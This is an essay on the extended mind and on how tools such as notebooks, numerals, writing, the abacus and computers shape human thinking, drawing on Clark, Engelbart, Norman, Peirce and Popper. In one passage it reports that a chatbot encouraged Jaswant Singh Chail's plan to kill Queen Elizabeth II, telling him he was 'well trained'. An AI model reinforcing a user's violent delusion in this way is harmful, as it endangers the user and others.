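Osler, following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, treats this as a matter of degree. How closely a tool is integrated with someone's thinking depends on, among other things, how much information passes between them, how long the connection lasts, how far the person trusts the tool, and how far they have adapted it to their own use. Otto's notebook scores highly, unlike a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days. This is a good way to describe tools, and it removes the need for a sharp boundary. But Rupert could accept all these scores, because a tool can be more or less closely connected with a mind without being more or less a part of it.

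### Does Otto know the address?

The argument about Otto concerns belief, which can be false. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote down 51st Street and so believes the museum is there. The real museum moved its exhibitions to Queens during building work from 2002 to 2004, so Inga and Otto would both have walked to the wrong place then. To know the address, Otto needs a true belief and whatever else knowledge requires.

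In 2010 the philosopher Duncan Pritchard connected the extended mind with the view that a person knows something only if their own cognitive ability deserves significant credit for their being right. His example is a man called Temp, who checks a room's temperature on a broken thermometer whose readings vary at random. Someone hidden in the room keeps adjusting the heating to match the thermometer. Temp is always right, and not by luck, but he does not know the temperature, because his success has nothing to do with his own abilities.

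Otto is in a better position. If he copied the address carefully from a museum leaflet and keeps his notebook in order, he deserves much of the credit for being right. So if the extended mind thesis is correct, Otto can know the address while the notebook is shut, and his knowledge is partly on paper. Accepting this means changing where we draw the boundary of the person, but we can keep the usual account of knowledge.

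If a carer wrote every entry, the carer would deserve most of the credit, but Otto could still know the address. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago comes to know the way to a famous tower by asking a stranger, although the stranger deserves most of the credit. Pritchard's phrase "to a significant degree" allows for such cases, but it also makes the requirement rather vague.

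A more awkward problem is that the requirements for belief and knowledge seem to conflict. Otto has to trust the entry automatically for it to count as his belief, but for it to count as knowledge, he should also be able to notice if a prankster has altered the notebook. The more carefully he checks each entry, the more he treats the notebook like a stranger's directions. Clark replied in 2015 that a person can be alert to errors without deliberately checking for them. Inga does not examine each memory, but some feel doubtful to her. Otto might similarly doubt an entry in unfamiliar handwriting and otherwise read on.

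### A notebook that writes its own entries

In a 2025 article for *Nature Communications*, Clark argued that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, that generative AI continues this, and that its users will have to become better at judging what to trust. In an interview that Downes quotes, he says that outside information is part of someone's mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows. He expects that more personalised AI will make this routine.

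A chatbot on a phone can easily meet the condition of constant use, but its availability is less certain. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

Information can also be in a system's store without being available. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a system called Digital Andy, in which a program finds relevant passages in 58 of Clark's publications and gives them to a language model, which answers questions in his manner. When the program searched by paragraph, Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. When it searched by longer sections of the same publications, the model failed to recognise that he had a cat. (Smart and colleagues were asking whether the *model* has an extended mind, not whether its user does. They concluded that it does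 not, though they did not all agree on the reason, which was that a separate program does the looking up, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself.)

A system that composes its answers also lacks the stable entry that made Otto's case persuasive. His notebook gives 53rd Street every time he opens it. If a model gives 53rd Street nine times out of ten and 54th Street the tenth, it is unclear what its user believes before asking. Composing answers does not by itself rule a system out, since people partly reconstruct their memories as they recall them. But we could not say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street if her memory gave her a different address every few days.

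Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model fails the condition of trust when people use it well. Its answers are sometimes wrong, so a sensible user checks them, and the model "is consulted, not extended". This is right about careful users, but Clark and Chalmers's condition requires only that a person trusts the source, whether or not they should. A careless user who believes everything the model produces would meet the condition, so carelessness would help to extend a person's mind. Margondai and colleagues prefer a looser notion of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic trust.

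Most composed answers fail the condition of past endorsement because the user has never seen them. A system that searched Otto's own notes would be an intermediate case. It might show him the entry about the museum, which he had once accepted, or a conclusion he had never drawn, such as that he could visit his dentist on the way.

In *The extended hollowed mind*, Klein and Klein (2025) object to treating such systems as extensions of the mind in the same way as earlier tools. They argue that calculators and search engines take over a procedure or the retrieval of information, whereas a language model can do the reasoning that connects pieces of information. The parity principle does not clearly support their objection. If a process in my head produced finished arguments without my being aware of the steps, we would probably call it part of my thinking, as we do with hunches. Zed Adams and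 Maher's condition supports the objection better, because a person who cannot explain or defend an argument is in a poor position to take responsibility for it.

Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can encourage its user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a loaded crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with a chatbot, which told him that he was "well trained". Osler argues that Chail's delusion was distributed across him and the chatbot, which served him as a tool for thinking and a kind of companion. But a human friend who wrote the same messages could have strengthened the delusion without being part of Chail's mind. The case therefore shows how much a chatbot can influence a belief, but it doesn't resolve the coupling objection.

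Even if the answers are true, students may deserve little credit for being right. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may make science students less active thinkers. Suppose a student asks a model why there are two high tides a day and receives a correct explanation. By Pritchard's standard, a student who checks the explanation against a textbook earns some credit for being right, while one who only copies it out earns very little. The student who copies may still know that the explanation is correct, as Lackey's visitor knows the way to the tower, but could not say why high tide comes later each day unless the model's answer had included the reason.

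## Do the tools for writing and drawing change what people can think?

People who say that writing transformed human thought usually mean that it changed people in a lasting way, but much of the evidence is about how writing helps people while they use it. A tool can help without causing a lasting change. For example, a student who copies out a chatbot's explanation of the tides may be no better at explaining tides without it. Similarly, someone may need paper every time they multiply two large numbers. Paper has changed them in a lasting way if practicing on it taught them to multiply in their head.

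### Engelbart's trained human

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was looking for better kinds of help, though he expected them to change people too. He pointed out that someone from a culture without cars has the same senses, memory and muscles as a city driver, but cannot drive through traffic. He called the things that make the difference *augmentation means*, and he distinguished four kinds:

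- *artifacts*, which are physical objects, including those for handling symbols;
- *language*, which is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols for them;
- *methodology*, which is the person's procedures and strategies for solving problems;
- *training*, which makes the person skilled enough to use the other three.

When a sailor works out the tide at a small harbour, the tide table and pencil are artifacts, and the numerals and the term "high water" are language. The methodology is adding a correction to the tide time for a larger port. Training lets the sailor do this correctly at night in a rolling cabin.

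Engelbart treated the trained person and these means as one system, because a change in one part can spread to the others. In the 1963 version of the framework, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that retypes any printed line the writer sweeps it along. At first this only saves typing. But once rearranging a draft takes almost no effort, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later, which is a different method of writing. Word processors have since made this method common.

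He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal only in the sense that the whole system would show more intelligence than an unaided person could, while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. He also described the person and the artifacts as separate domains that exchange energy, so he did not need the extension claim. A person with a pencil can outperform a person without one even if the pencil is not part of anyone's mind.

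### From hot coffee to computers

Engelbart described four stages in the development of human thinking. In the first, people handle concepts without symbols. For example, someone lets a door swing shut, pictures a person behind them carrying hot coffee, and reaches back to stop the door. In the second, people handle symbols in their heads. A shepherd with twenty-seven sheep can remember that number and count them instead of remembering what each one looks like. In the third, people move some of the symbols outside their heads, with a stick in sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth, a machine stores, rearranges and displays the symbols at the person's direction. Engelbart was concerned here only with how writing helps one person think, not with how it helps people communicate.

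The 1962 report called these stages a historical progression, but the 1963 version called them "not necessarily historical". The later wording is better, because the stages can come in another order. For example, a shepherd can use external symbols without any number words by dropping a pebble into a bag for each sheep that leaves the fold and taking one out for each that returns.

The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers, so they provide something close to a test of the sheep example. In 2008 the psychologist Michael Frank and colleagues asked Pirahã adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools of thread. The adults did this well when the spools stayed in view in a row, but made mistakes when the experimenters hid the spools or dropped them into a can. This suggests that number words help people keep track of exact quantities they cannot see, but are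 not needed to match quantities they can see. The second claim is disputed, because in 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported mistakes even with the spools in view, in a village where nobody had taught counting.

### Two routes from tools to thought

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart added a hypothesis, which he called Neo-Whorfian, that the means people have for handling external symbols directly affect how a culture's language and its capacity for effective thinking develop.

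If both hypotheses are true, tools affect thought directly and by changing language. For example, a clerk with paper will attempt calculations that a clerk without it would never begin, and will get into the habit of breaking problems into written steps. If writing is slow, people may also come to prefer short signs for common ideas, and their children will then learn to think with those signs.

Engelbart considered the objection that people change their language when it gets in the way. He replied that English has changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life has, or we could no longer read him. But Engelbart's own definition of language includes charts, tables and notations, and these have changed greatly since Shakespeare's death, with the invention of calculus notation, chemical formulas and the bar graph.

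The argument based on language also depends on how far Whorf was right that language shapes thought. Later experiments have mostly found modest effects. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are slightly quicker to tell two blues apart when the two have different names. English speakers show no such advantage, though they can tell the same blues apart.

Another difficulty is the vagueness of the word "affect". Almost any effect of tools on language and thinking would confirm the hypothesis, including the obvious one that people can do longer sums on paper. The hypothesis becomes interesting if it means that tools influence which concepts people form. Engelbart tried to show this by having people write with a pencil tied to a brick.

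### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart found it hard to imagine the effects of a better writing tool, so he made a worse one. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Tool | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 |
| Pencil | 20 |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, larger writing | 42 |

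Writing with the brick took more than three times as long. Writing larger saved some of the time but used more paper, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. These are the only measurements, and they seem to come from a single writer with no practice. Someone who had written with a brick since childhood would presumably have done better.

Engelbart then asked what would have become of a civilisation that had no better tool. He suggested that commerce and government would have kept fewer or different records, that people would have been less willing to calculate, write out long arguments or try new concepts, and that their symbols would have needed fewer strokes. These guesses are plausible, but none of them follows from the timings. Engelbart claimed only that they gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. Roach (2024), in *Writing Bricks*, quotes a later talk in which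 Engelbart called it "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do. Roach thinks Engelbart's point was to question familiar designs, and does not think he believed that technology determines what we think.

Engelbart's own figures for the typewriter are a problem for this inference. The typewriter was nearly three times as fast as the pencil, so the step from pencil to typewriter was almost as large as the step from a pencil tied to a brick to an ordinary pencil. Typewriters greatly changed offices, but it is hard to name a concept that people owe to them. Engelbart could answer that typewriters are bad at equations and diagrams, and that their users already had pencils. If so, what a tool lets people write matters as well as how fast they can write it.

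Psychologists have since compared slower and faster writing tools. In 2014 Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer reported that students who took lecture notes by hand wrote fewer words than students who typed, but did better on conceptual questions. One explanation was that slow writers have to select and rephrase, so a slower tool might help people learn. But when Heather Urry and colleagues repeated the 2014 study's first experiment with 142 students in 2021, the typists again wrote more words, and the two groups did about equally well on the questions. The speed of the tool seems to make little difference to what people learn from a single lecture, though neither experiment could detect an effect that takes years or generations.

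Engelbart's other example shows how hard such effects are to isolate. He imagined a pocket device that could display a one-paragraph definition in under three seconds, and asked how it would affect vocabulary, schooling and people's willingness to explore unfamiliar subjects. Most people now carry something much better. But so much else has changed since 1962 that nobody can say which differences in how we think are due to quick definitions.

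### Oranges, rings and coffee

"The power of the unaided mind is highly overrated", wrote the psychologist Donald Norman, in *The Power of Representation*. His best-known experimental evidence comes from a puzzle for waiters. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, asked 18 students at the University of California, San Diego, to rearrange three objects of different sizes among three places. The puzzle is a version of the Tower of Hanoi and has three rules:

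1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Put an object only where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in any place.

Each student solved the puzzle with three sets of objects, in varying order. With plastic oranges on plates, the student had to remember all three rules. With rings on poles, the largest ring in a stack was always on top, so nobody could break the third rule. With stacked cups full of coffee, a student could not move a cup from under another one, and putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so the student had to remember only the first rule.

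*The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. The shortest solution takes seven moves in every version.

| Objects | Rules to remember | Seconds | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

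Chance could easily explain the difference between rings and coffee, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between oranges and coffee. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember. This is partly trivial, since nobody can pull a ring out from under another ring, but the objects did not force anyone to finish sooner.

The students had learned the rules, since they had to recite them twice without a mistake before they started. Zhang and Norman suggest that keeping the rules in mind left less room for planning. A comparison between two other groups, of 24 students each, is consistent with this. Students with three rules to remember took 21.5 seconds for each move in the shortest solution, while those whose objects enforced two of the three rules took 9.0 seconds.

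The coffee example also shows that a rule built into objects may still depend on knowledge in the head. Nothing physically prevents a person from spilling coffee. As Zhang and Norman acknowledge, the cups enforced the second rule only because the students knew that waiters should not spill it.

The experiment is good evidence that moving information out of the head can make a problem much easier. Zhang concludes that external representations are "an indispensable part of cognition", but the students did solve the version with oranges, so the objects were helpful rather than necessary. With three students for each order of play, the experiment was too small to show whether practice with the cups made anyone better at the oranges.

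### Turning the pieces

Tetris players can change the display by pressing a button that rotates the falling piece. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, distinguished two reasons for pressing it. A *pragmatic* action brings the piece closer to where it has to go, and an *epistemic* action makes the thinking easier.

In their version of the game, pieces turned in only one direction. A piece with four orientations should therefore need an average of 1.5 turns, since it is equally likely to need none, one, two or three. Players averaged more turns than that. They sometimes began turning a piece within a tenth of a second, when part of it was still above the screen and they could hardly have decided where to put it. They were more likely to turn a piece early when the visible part did not reveal which piece it was, and turning it let them see its whole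 shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

The estimate that a quarter turn takes about a second to do mentally is less certain, because it comes from a pilot study with three players. But the gap is so large that the button would probably still be faster even if the estimate were badly off.

It is less clear whether players keep using epistemic actions as they improve. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, write that experts routinely turn pieces more than they need to, perhaps because seeing a piece in several positions helps them remember it. But Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found that the best players hardly used epistemic actions. They studied 173 games by 59 players, most of them from two tournaments, and the players' best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305 points.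 By the two loosest criteria, epistemic actions became more common as players went from poor to fair and then declined.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Destefano and colleagues estimate that, even after 20 hours of practice, two players in an earlier study by Kirsh and Maglio were no better than the two weakest groups in the Destefano study. The Destefano version of the game also showed each piece whole from the start, so turning a piece early could not reveal more of it. A player who moves a piece right and then left may be checking its position or may just have thought of a better move, and a record of key presses cannot show which.

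If the decline is real, practice with the button may teach players to do without it, which would be a lasting change. But the study compared different people, so the decline may only show that those who are quick at turning shapes in their heads become the best players.

### LXXIII times XXVII

Written numerals are closer to what Engelbart had in mind than rings or falling blocks are, because people invented them for handling numbers. In *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, Zhang and Patel (2006) divide the information used in written multiplication between memory and the page. Memory holds the meanings of the digits, the addition and multiplication tables and the procedure, while the page holds the digits and their positions.

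Zhang and Norman mention 73 × 27 as a sum that is easier in Arabic than in Roman numerals. In Arabic numerals it goes like this:

73 × 7 = 511
73 × 20 = 1,460
511 + 1,460 = 1,971

The first line takes two products from the multiplication table (7 × 3 and 7 × 7) and one addition to include the 2 carried from 21. The second line takes two more products. Adding the lines takes two additions, since the other two columns only need copying. That makes seven steps, and between them a person has to remember at most the carried 2.

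In Roman numerals, one can multiply LXXIII by each symbol of XXVII in turn:

X × LXXIII = DCCXXX (twice)
V × LXXIII = CCLLLVVV
I × LXXIII = LXXIII (twice)

Sorting all the symbols by size gives

DD CCCCCC LLLLL XXXXXXXXXX VVV IIIIII

It remains to exchange five I's for a V, two V's for an X, and so on up to M. After ten exchanges the answer is MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971. (The shorter form MCMLXXI is more familiar from film credits.)

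Done symbol by symbol, this multiplication takes thirty products and ten exchanges. Copying the repeated lines reduces the products to eighteen but still leaves 32 symbols to sort. However, it involves no carrying, and the products are easy to remember. Arabic numerals require the multiplication table from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, which has 36 different products. Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth found the same trade-off in 2008 when they modelled both kinds of arithmetic on a computer. Roman numerals required less memory but many more operations on the page.

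Users of Arabic numerals must learn more beforehand than users of Roman numerals, but they write much less, so it is a mistake to say that Arabic numerals are better because they leave less for the mind to do. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Romans, who mostly calculated with counters on a board and used numerals to record the result.

A notation might also give people new concepts, such as zero. When a digit's value depends on its position, writers need some way to mark an empty place. Babylonian scribes had a sign for this by about 300 BC, but no surviving tablet shows them using it as a number to add or multiply. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta stated rules for calculating with zero in AD 628. The sign may well have made it easier to think of zero as a number, but people could use it for centuries without doing so.

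### An abacus in the head

*On cognitive artifacts*, a short text by a cognitive anthropologist, compares devices for calculating and measuring to "a brain prosthesis". It adds that not all cultures have many of these devices, and that how mind and device work together is "a rather neglected question". Psychologists have begun to answer that question for the abacus. Practised users can go on calculating without the abacus, which makes it different from most prostheses.

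Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. After long practice, some users can add a list of numbers without the abacus by imagining how the beads would move. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned to do this. Their accuracy suggested that they pictured each column as a separate unit and could hold only three or four columns at once, about as many separate objects as people can usually keep in visual memory. The design of the abacus let the children fit a large number into an ordinary visual memory.

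Frank and Barner also asked people to calculate while dealing with distracting speech. The speech disrupted trained users much less than untrained people, which suggests that the trained users were not relying mainly on words. Their method came from an artifact and largely bypassed language, so it is a good example of Engelbart's direct route, and learning it changed the users in a lasting way.

The change appears to be narrow. Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 Indian schoolchildren to abacus training or ordinary mathematics lessons and followed them for three years. They reported in 2016 that the abacus group became better at arithmetic, but not at more general abilities such as working memory. Children who began with good spatial memory gained the most. A one-year trial in an American school, published in 2018, found no significant advantage even in arithmetic. It seems to take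 years to learn to calculate on an imagined abacus, and the benefit seems limited to arithmetic.

### Does literacy create new ways of thinking?

Several scholars have made much larger claims for writing. Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* (1963) that the Greeks before Plato had to preserve their knowledge in verse and story, which are easy to remember. He thought the alphabet freed them from this and made abstract prose possible. The anthropologist Jack Goody stressed that readers can compare written statements side by side, which makes it easier to notice a contradiction between statements made a year apart than if both had been spoken. Goody also thought that lists and tables encourage people to sort things into exact categories, since a word in a table must go in one column or another. Walter Ong summed up the general view in 1982 with the phrase "writing restructures consciousness".

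Goody's mechanism is the most convincing part of this. Popper similarly valued written theories because they stay fixed while people criticise them, and Peirce valued diagrams for the same reason. But these advantages depend on having the page in front of you. The claim that literate people also reason differently without the page goes further.

The usual evidence that writing changes what people can think came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who visited villages in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. He told people that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who could not read declined to answer because they had never been there. People with a little education usually said white. But they had learned to read in classes, where teachers also ask pupils to answer questions from the information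 given, so Luria could not tell whether literacy or schooling made the difference.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which dates from about the 1830s and has a sign for each syllable. Men usually learned it from friends or relatives, without going to school, and used it for letters and records. Some Vai learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, others learned English at school, and many knew no script at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled people who could read with unschooled people who could not.

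*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that knowing the Vai script had no general effect on how people sorted objects or solved logical puzzles like Luria's. Schooling did have effects, above all on how well people explained their answers. Literacy helped with tasks that resembled what each group did with its script. Readers of Vai were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which is rather like writing a letter. They were also better at piecing together a sentence from separately spoken syllables, as they had to do with written syllables when reading. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at memorising a list that grew by one word at a time, which is how they had learned to recite the text.

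This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read by itself gives a person a new way of reasoning. It is weaker evidence against Goody, who was mainly writing about societies. The Vai used their script for letters, accounts and diaries, and had no large body of written argument in it to compare and criticise. A script might change what people think only after generations of readers have written books and replied to one another. The evidence is also weaker against Engelbart's hypothesis, which concerns how a culture's language and thinking develop over time. But these long-term effects are hard to test, because societies that have had books for centuries usually also have schools, cities and specialists, and there is no case like the Vai in which to separate the effects of books from the effects of the rest.

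### Hearing separate sounds

Some lasting effects of literacy are well established. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, including some who could not read and some who had learned only as adults. Part of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words in readers, even those who had learned as adults. The same area responded slightly less to faces, as if reading had taken over part of it. A 2019 study in India confirmed that literacy strengthens visual responses but did not find weaker responses to other images. These are changes in how people see, and connecting them with how people reason would take more evidence.

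The best evidence that a script can give people a new concept comes from research on the sounds of speech. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a word, as one might turn "stable" into "table". On invented words, adults who had never learned to read succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly three quarters for adults from similar backgrounds who had learned to read late. Both groups had spoken Portuguese all their lives, but only the readers could easily treat a syllable as a series of separate sounds.

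Literacy classes might have taught the second group other useful things, such as how to take a test. Charles Read and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1986 Chinese study by comparing people who could all read. They gave a similar task to adults who knew only Chinese characters, which do not spell out individual sounds, and to adults who also knew pinyin, an alphabetic spelling of Chinese. On invented words, the characters-only group again succeeded about a fifth of the time, and the pinyin group more than four fifths. The pinyin group was younger, since Chinese schools began teaching pinyin only in 1958, but age is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

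Here the means of writing affected how people think about their language, much as Engelbart proposed, and the effect remains even when there is nothing to read. But an alphabet may not be the only way to acquire the concept. More than two thousand years ago, Indian grammarians described the individual sounds of Sanskrit and how the mouth makes them, and they may have worked largely without writing.

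## Is the computer a thinking machine or a machine to think with?

Engelbart saw the computer as a new means of handling symbols that would help people think, as writing had. Other researchers of his time wanted to build machines that could do the thinking themselves. Skagestad called Engelbart's project intelligence augmentation to distinguish it from artificial intelligence. Ransdell (2002) reports in *The Relevance Of Peircean Semiotic To Computational Intelligence Augmentation* that Skagestad traced artificial intelligence to Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936 and intelligence augmentation to Vannevar Bush's memex of 1945.

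### The universal machine and the memex

Turing, a British mathematician, wanted to know what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a limited number of states. A table of rules lists, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, it starts at the right-hand digit. If the square holds a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square holds a 0 or is empty, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

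Turing proved that a single machine can do the work of any other if somebody writes the other machine's table of instructions on its tape. This *universal* machine is the idea behind the programmable computer. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Bush, an engineer who ran the American government's wartime research office, imagined a desk that held its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm. The owner could bring up two items side by side, press a key to link them, and then call up either one from the other. A series of links made a trail. In Bush's example, the owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. They link an encyclopedia article to a history, add textbook pages on elasticity and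 insert a page of their own notes. Years later, when the subject comes up in conversation, they can retrace the trail and copy it for a friend.

In Skagestad's view, the personal computer needed both the Turing machine, the ancestor of its internal workings, and the memex, the ancestor of much of its user interface. Turing and Bush were working on different problems, so their answers were not rivals, but they had different ideas of what people are. According to Skagestad, Turing saw a person as essentially a machine, while Bush saw a person as a user of machines and wanted "machines to think with, not machines that think".

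Turing and Bush do not fall neatly on opposite sides of this question. Turing modelled his machine on a person writing on squared paper, so he mechanised a mind that was already using external symbols. Bush expected machines to do some of the reasoning. In the essay that introduced the memex, he wrote that a device made of relays could take in premises and turn out one conclusion after another.

### What Popper and Peirce each supply

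Turing's followers had a theory of mind to go with their project, since they held that thinking is computation. Bush and Engelbart had no comparable theory, and Skagestad looked for one in Popper and Peirce.

He took from Popper the idea that people evolve by making organs outside their bodies. On this view, a computer is such an organ, like spectacles or a library, and people can keep improving it while their brains stay the same. But this does not make using a computer part of thinking. Popper placed thinking in World 2, so someone could accept all of Popper's account of external organs and still regard a computer as only a place to keep the results of thought.

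For Peirce, thinking consists in interpreting signs, and some trains of thought are too long to manage without external signs. If so, better means of making and rearranging signs can change the thinking itself. Skagestad connects this idea with Engelbart's Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. According to Ransdell, Skagestad considered Peirce's theory more adequate than Popper's.

The combined argument gives designers reason to expect that new tools will make new thoughts possible. It does not show that any particular tool will improve anyone's thinking, and it applies to pencils as well as computers.

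### Interaction and dialogue

Ransdell, another Peirce scholar, accepted most of this but objected that Skagestad never explained what makes intelligence augmentation a single project. Skagestad referred at different points to the personal computer, the user interface, networks and hypertext (text with links like those of the memex). All of these belong to the tradition, but Skagestad did not show that any one of them underlies the rest.

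Ransdell's own "hunch" was that they have interactive computing in common. He had in mind early adventure games, in which the player explores a cave by typing commands and the program displays a description of what is there. He argued that the player was not following an algorithm, whatever algorithms the machine was running, so the player and machine together were doing something other than carrying out an algorithm.

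That last step assumes that human thinking is not algorithmic, which Turing's followers would deny. But the emphasis on interaction fits the history. When Engelbart wrote his 1962 report, most users handed in their programs on punched cards and waited for a printout. He described an architect at a large screen who changes the plan of a building and sees the drawing change at once. He called the computer the architect's "clerk". As a definition, however, interaction is too broad, because it also covers slot machines.

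Ransdell developed a second proposal at greater length. If all thought is in signs, and every sign calls for an interpretation, then thought has the form of a dialogue, even when a person thinks alone. Intelligence can therefore improve when people get better at asserting, questioning and objecting. His example was the automated archive of physics papers that Paul Ginsparg set up at Los Alamos. Physicists had long circulated papers before publication, but mainly among well-connected colleagues. When an author deposits a paper in the archive, the program emails the abstract to everyone who has asked for papers in that field. A reader who disagrees can deposit a reply there.

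The programming was simple, but it interested Ransdell because it supported the obligations of serious publication. Authors must sincerely hold their conclusions and give enough detail for others to test them, and readers who see a serious flaw must point it out. This proposal is more useful than the one about interaction because it gives designers the definite goal of helping inquirers criticise one another.

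However, neither proposal can separate intelligence augmentation from artificial intelligence anymore, because a chatbot is interactive and works through dialogue, but the same model can also solve problems by itself.

### What Peirce expected of machines

In 1887 Peirce, in *Logical Machines*, asked how much of "the business of thinking" a machine could do, and how much people would have to leave to "the living mind". He had two real machines to consider, one by the English economist William Stanley Jevons and a better one by his own former student Allan Marquand. Both worked by ruling out combinations of letters. With three letters, where a small letter means "not", there are eight combinations:

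ABC, ABc, AbC, Abc, aBC, aBc, abC, abc

The premise "All A is B" rules out AbC and Abc. The premise "All B is C" rules out ABc and aBc. Of the four combinations left, only ABC contains A, and it also contains C, so all A is C. But the user has to notice this. Peirce complained that the machines only list the possible combinations and leave people to pick out the conclusion.

Peirce thought the secret of reasoning machines was simple: the parts of the machine must stand in the same relation as the things it reasons about. If one event in a machine always causes a second, and the second always causes a third, then "if A then C" holds in the machine although nobody put it there. In this sense, he wrote, every machine is a reasoning machine, and a chemist's flasks are "instruments of thought". So he would not have accepted a choice between machines that reason and machines to reason with. *Sign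 machines* draws on Peirce to reject a similar choice, between intelligent thought and mechanical processes.

Peirce nevertheless thought that all machines have two weaknesses. First, they lack initiative and cannot find their own problems or choose between possible procedures. He gave the example of a geometrical proof by Karl von Staudt, which starts from a few simple premises but takes 70 or 80 steps, and asked how a machine could ever find its way through. He did not consider the lack of initiative a defect, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours". Second, a machine's capacity is fixed. It does only what its maker designed it to do, whereas a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go further.

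Turing's universal machine overcame the limit on capacity, at least in theory, by giving the machine its own endless supply of paper and letting it work from any table of rules. Recent AI systems have overcome much of the lack of initiative. The Claude model that found an algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input had to choose among far more procedures than a reader of von Staudt does. But it was still working on a problem that humans had posed, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis it refuted.

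Skagestad notes that Peirce thought the machines of his day, including the calculating engine Charles Babbage designed, could not make theorematic deductions, in which the reasoner has to introduce something new. Peirce left open whether later machines could. They can, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to introduce many things that the hypothesis does not mention. *Peirce and Formalization of Thought* attributes to Peirce the view that some machines extend people's thinking and others literally think, but that no computer will ever think in a fully human way. The last claim is more definite than anything in the 1887 article.

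Peirce was bolder in *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript. He wrote that it had become "a mere question of expense" to build a machine that would grind out every known theorem of arithmetic and then advance the subject faster than people were doing. He asked whether we should call it a reasoning machine, and thought it would be wasteful to refuse merely because it was not conscious. His test was self-criticism. Someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without knowing why it works is not really reasoning, because they would go on applying it if it were wrong. A reasoner is always ready to re-examine the method, so a machine would reason only if it would itself correct any defect it had.

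By this test, a proof checker such as Lean does not reason, however reliable it is. We trust its rules because we have examined them ourselves. A model that tries a proof, finds a mistake and changes its approach comes much closer. While it works, such a model usually cannot change the habits it acquired in training, so its developers have to make the deeper corrections. But people cannot re-examine all their habits either, and Peirce accepted that self-criticism is never complete. On this test, the difference between the model and a mathematician seems to be one of degree.

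### Popper's answer

Popper did not hesitate to say, in his 1978 lecture, that computers cannot think. He valued them as he valued pencils, and Skagestad recalls that he liked to cite Einstein's remark that his pencil was cleverer than he was. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles, Popper advised against taking up Turing's challenge to name something that people can do and no computer ever could. He reasoned that a precise enough description of the ability would help somebody to program it.

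This was good advice, but it means no achievement by a computer could count against his answer. If thinking belongs to World 2, a machine without conscious experience does not think, whatever it proves. The recent proofs are, if anything, better examples of knowledge without a knowing subject than his tables of logarithms.

AI systems cause more trouble for Popper's claim that theories affect the physical world only through minds. An AI system can read a paper that none of its developers has seen, write a program that uses the paper's method, and run it. Popper could answer that the developers' minds are still involved, because they built the system. But his argument was that theories act through people who understand them, and these developers may know nothing about the theory.

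### One machine, two uses

Skagestad's division describes designers' aims better than it describes machines. The Coast Survey's tide-predicting machines both replaced clerks' calculations and helped sailors plan. A language model can likewise suggest a better word to someone writing a letter, or work for hours on a problem that no person is looking at.

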